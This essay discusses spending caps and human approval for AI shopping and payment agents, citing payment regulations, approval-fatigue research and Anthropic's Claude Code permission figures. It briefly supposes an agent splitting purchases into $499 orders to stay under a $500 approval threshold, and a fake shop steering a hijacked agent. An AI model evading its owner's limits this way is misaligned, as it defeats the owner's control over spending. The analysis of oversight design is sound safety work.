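Dollar thresholds reappear with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or paying invoices with little supervision. The user sets an amount above which the agent must get approval. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary official guide, suggests human approval before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, including payments. It adds that users may set their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (2025) lets a user sign an instruction with a price limit that the agent can act on while the user is away.

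A limit on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent with a $500 limit can spend $4,990 in ten purchases of $499. The agent may not intend to evade the limit. If its instructions are to finish a job without bothering its owner, it may find that smaller orders go through. A fraudster who tricks the agent with a fake shop would price everything at $499. A cumulative limit works whatever the reason for the split, whereas the law against structuring cash deposits requires proof of motive.

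Payment rules limited running totals as well as single payments before AI agents arrived. EU rules normally require customers to prove their identity in two ways for an online payment, for example with a password and a phone. A 2018 regulation lets a bank skip this for payments of up to €30, but the bank must ask again once the customer's earlier unchecked payments exceed €100 in total or number more than five, depending on which limit the bank uses. Britain's open banking standard for variable recurring payments, which let an app move money repeatedly under one consent, requires a maximum for each payment and another for a period such as a month.

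The period a cap covers matters as much as its amount. A cap of $500 a day allows $15,000 in a 30-day month, so an owner who could bear to lose only $2,000 also needs a monthly cap. Someone who runs ten agents needs one cap for all of them, because ten agents with the same individual cap can together spend ten times that amount.

Lowering the limit for safety sends the owner more requests, and people stop reading requests that come often. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a week: 80 at $15, 15 at $80 and five at $600. Suppose also that 2% of the money, or $108, goes to things the owner didn't want. The catch rates in this table are invented, but they fall as requests increase, as the evidence on reviewers suggests they would.

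| Agent must ask about purchases above | Requests a week | Catch rate | Unwanted spending stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | 80% | $48 |
| $50 | 20 | 50% | $42 |
| $0 | 100 | 20% | $22 |

Asking about every purchase stops less than half as much as asking about five. With the $500 limit, ordinary spending that needs no approval is $2,400 a week. The owner could therefore add a weekly cap of $2,500, which would hardly ever interrupt normal use but would stop a hijacked agent after five purchases of $499.

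Evidence of this fatigue predates AI agents. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of hospital software that warns doctors about drug risks and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Attackers also exploit this fatigue. In 2022, someone with a stolen password sent an Uber contractor repeated login requests until the contractor accepted one.

For AI agents, the best figures come from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. It would be more useful to know how many harmful requests they approve. But Anthropic treats the volume of requests as a danger in itself. Its engineers found that confining the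 agent to a sealed-off part of the computer, where it can do little damage, cut the number of requests by 84%.

Experienced users also move away from approving each step. In another Anthropic study from 2026, new users let the tool run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with hundreds of sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced advance approval with watching the agent and interrupting it. That works for code, which a programmer can usually restore to an earlier version. It is a poor substitute for a spending limit, because the money may be gone before the owner steps in.
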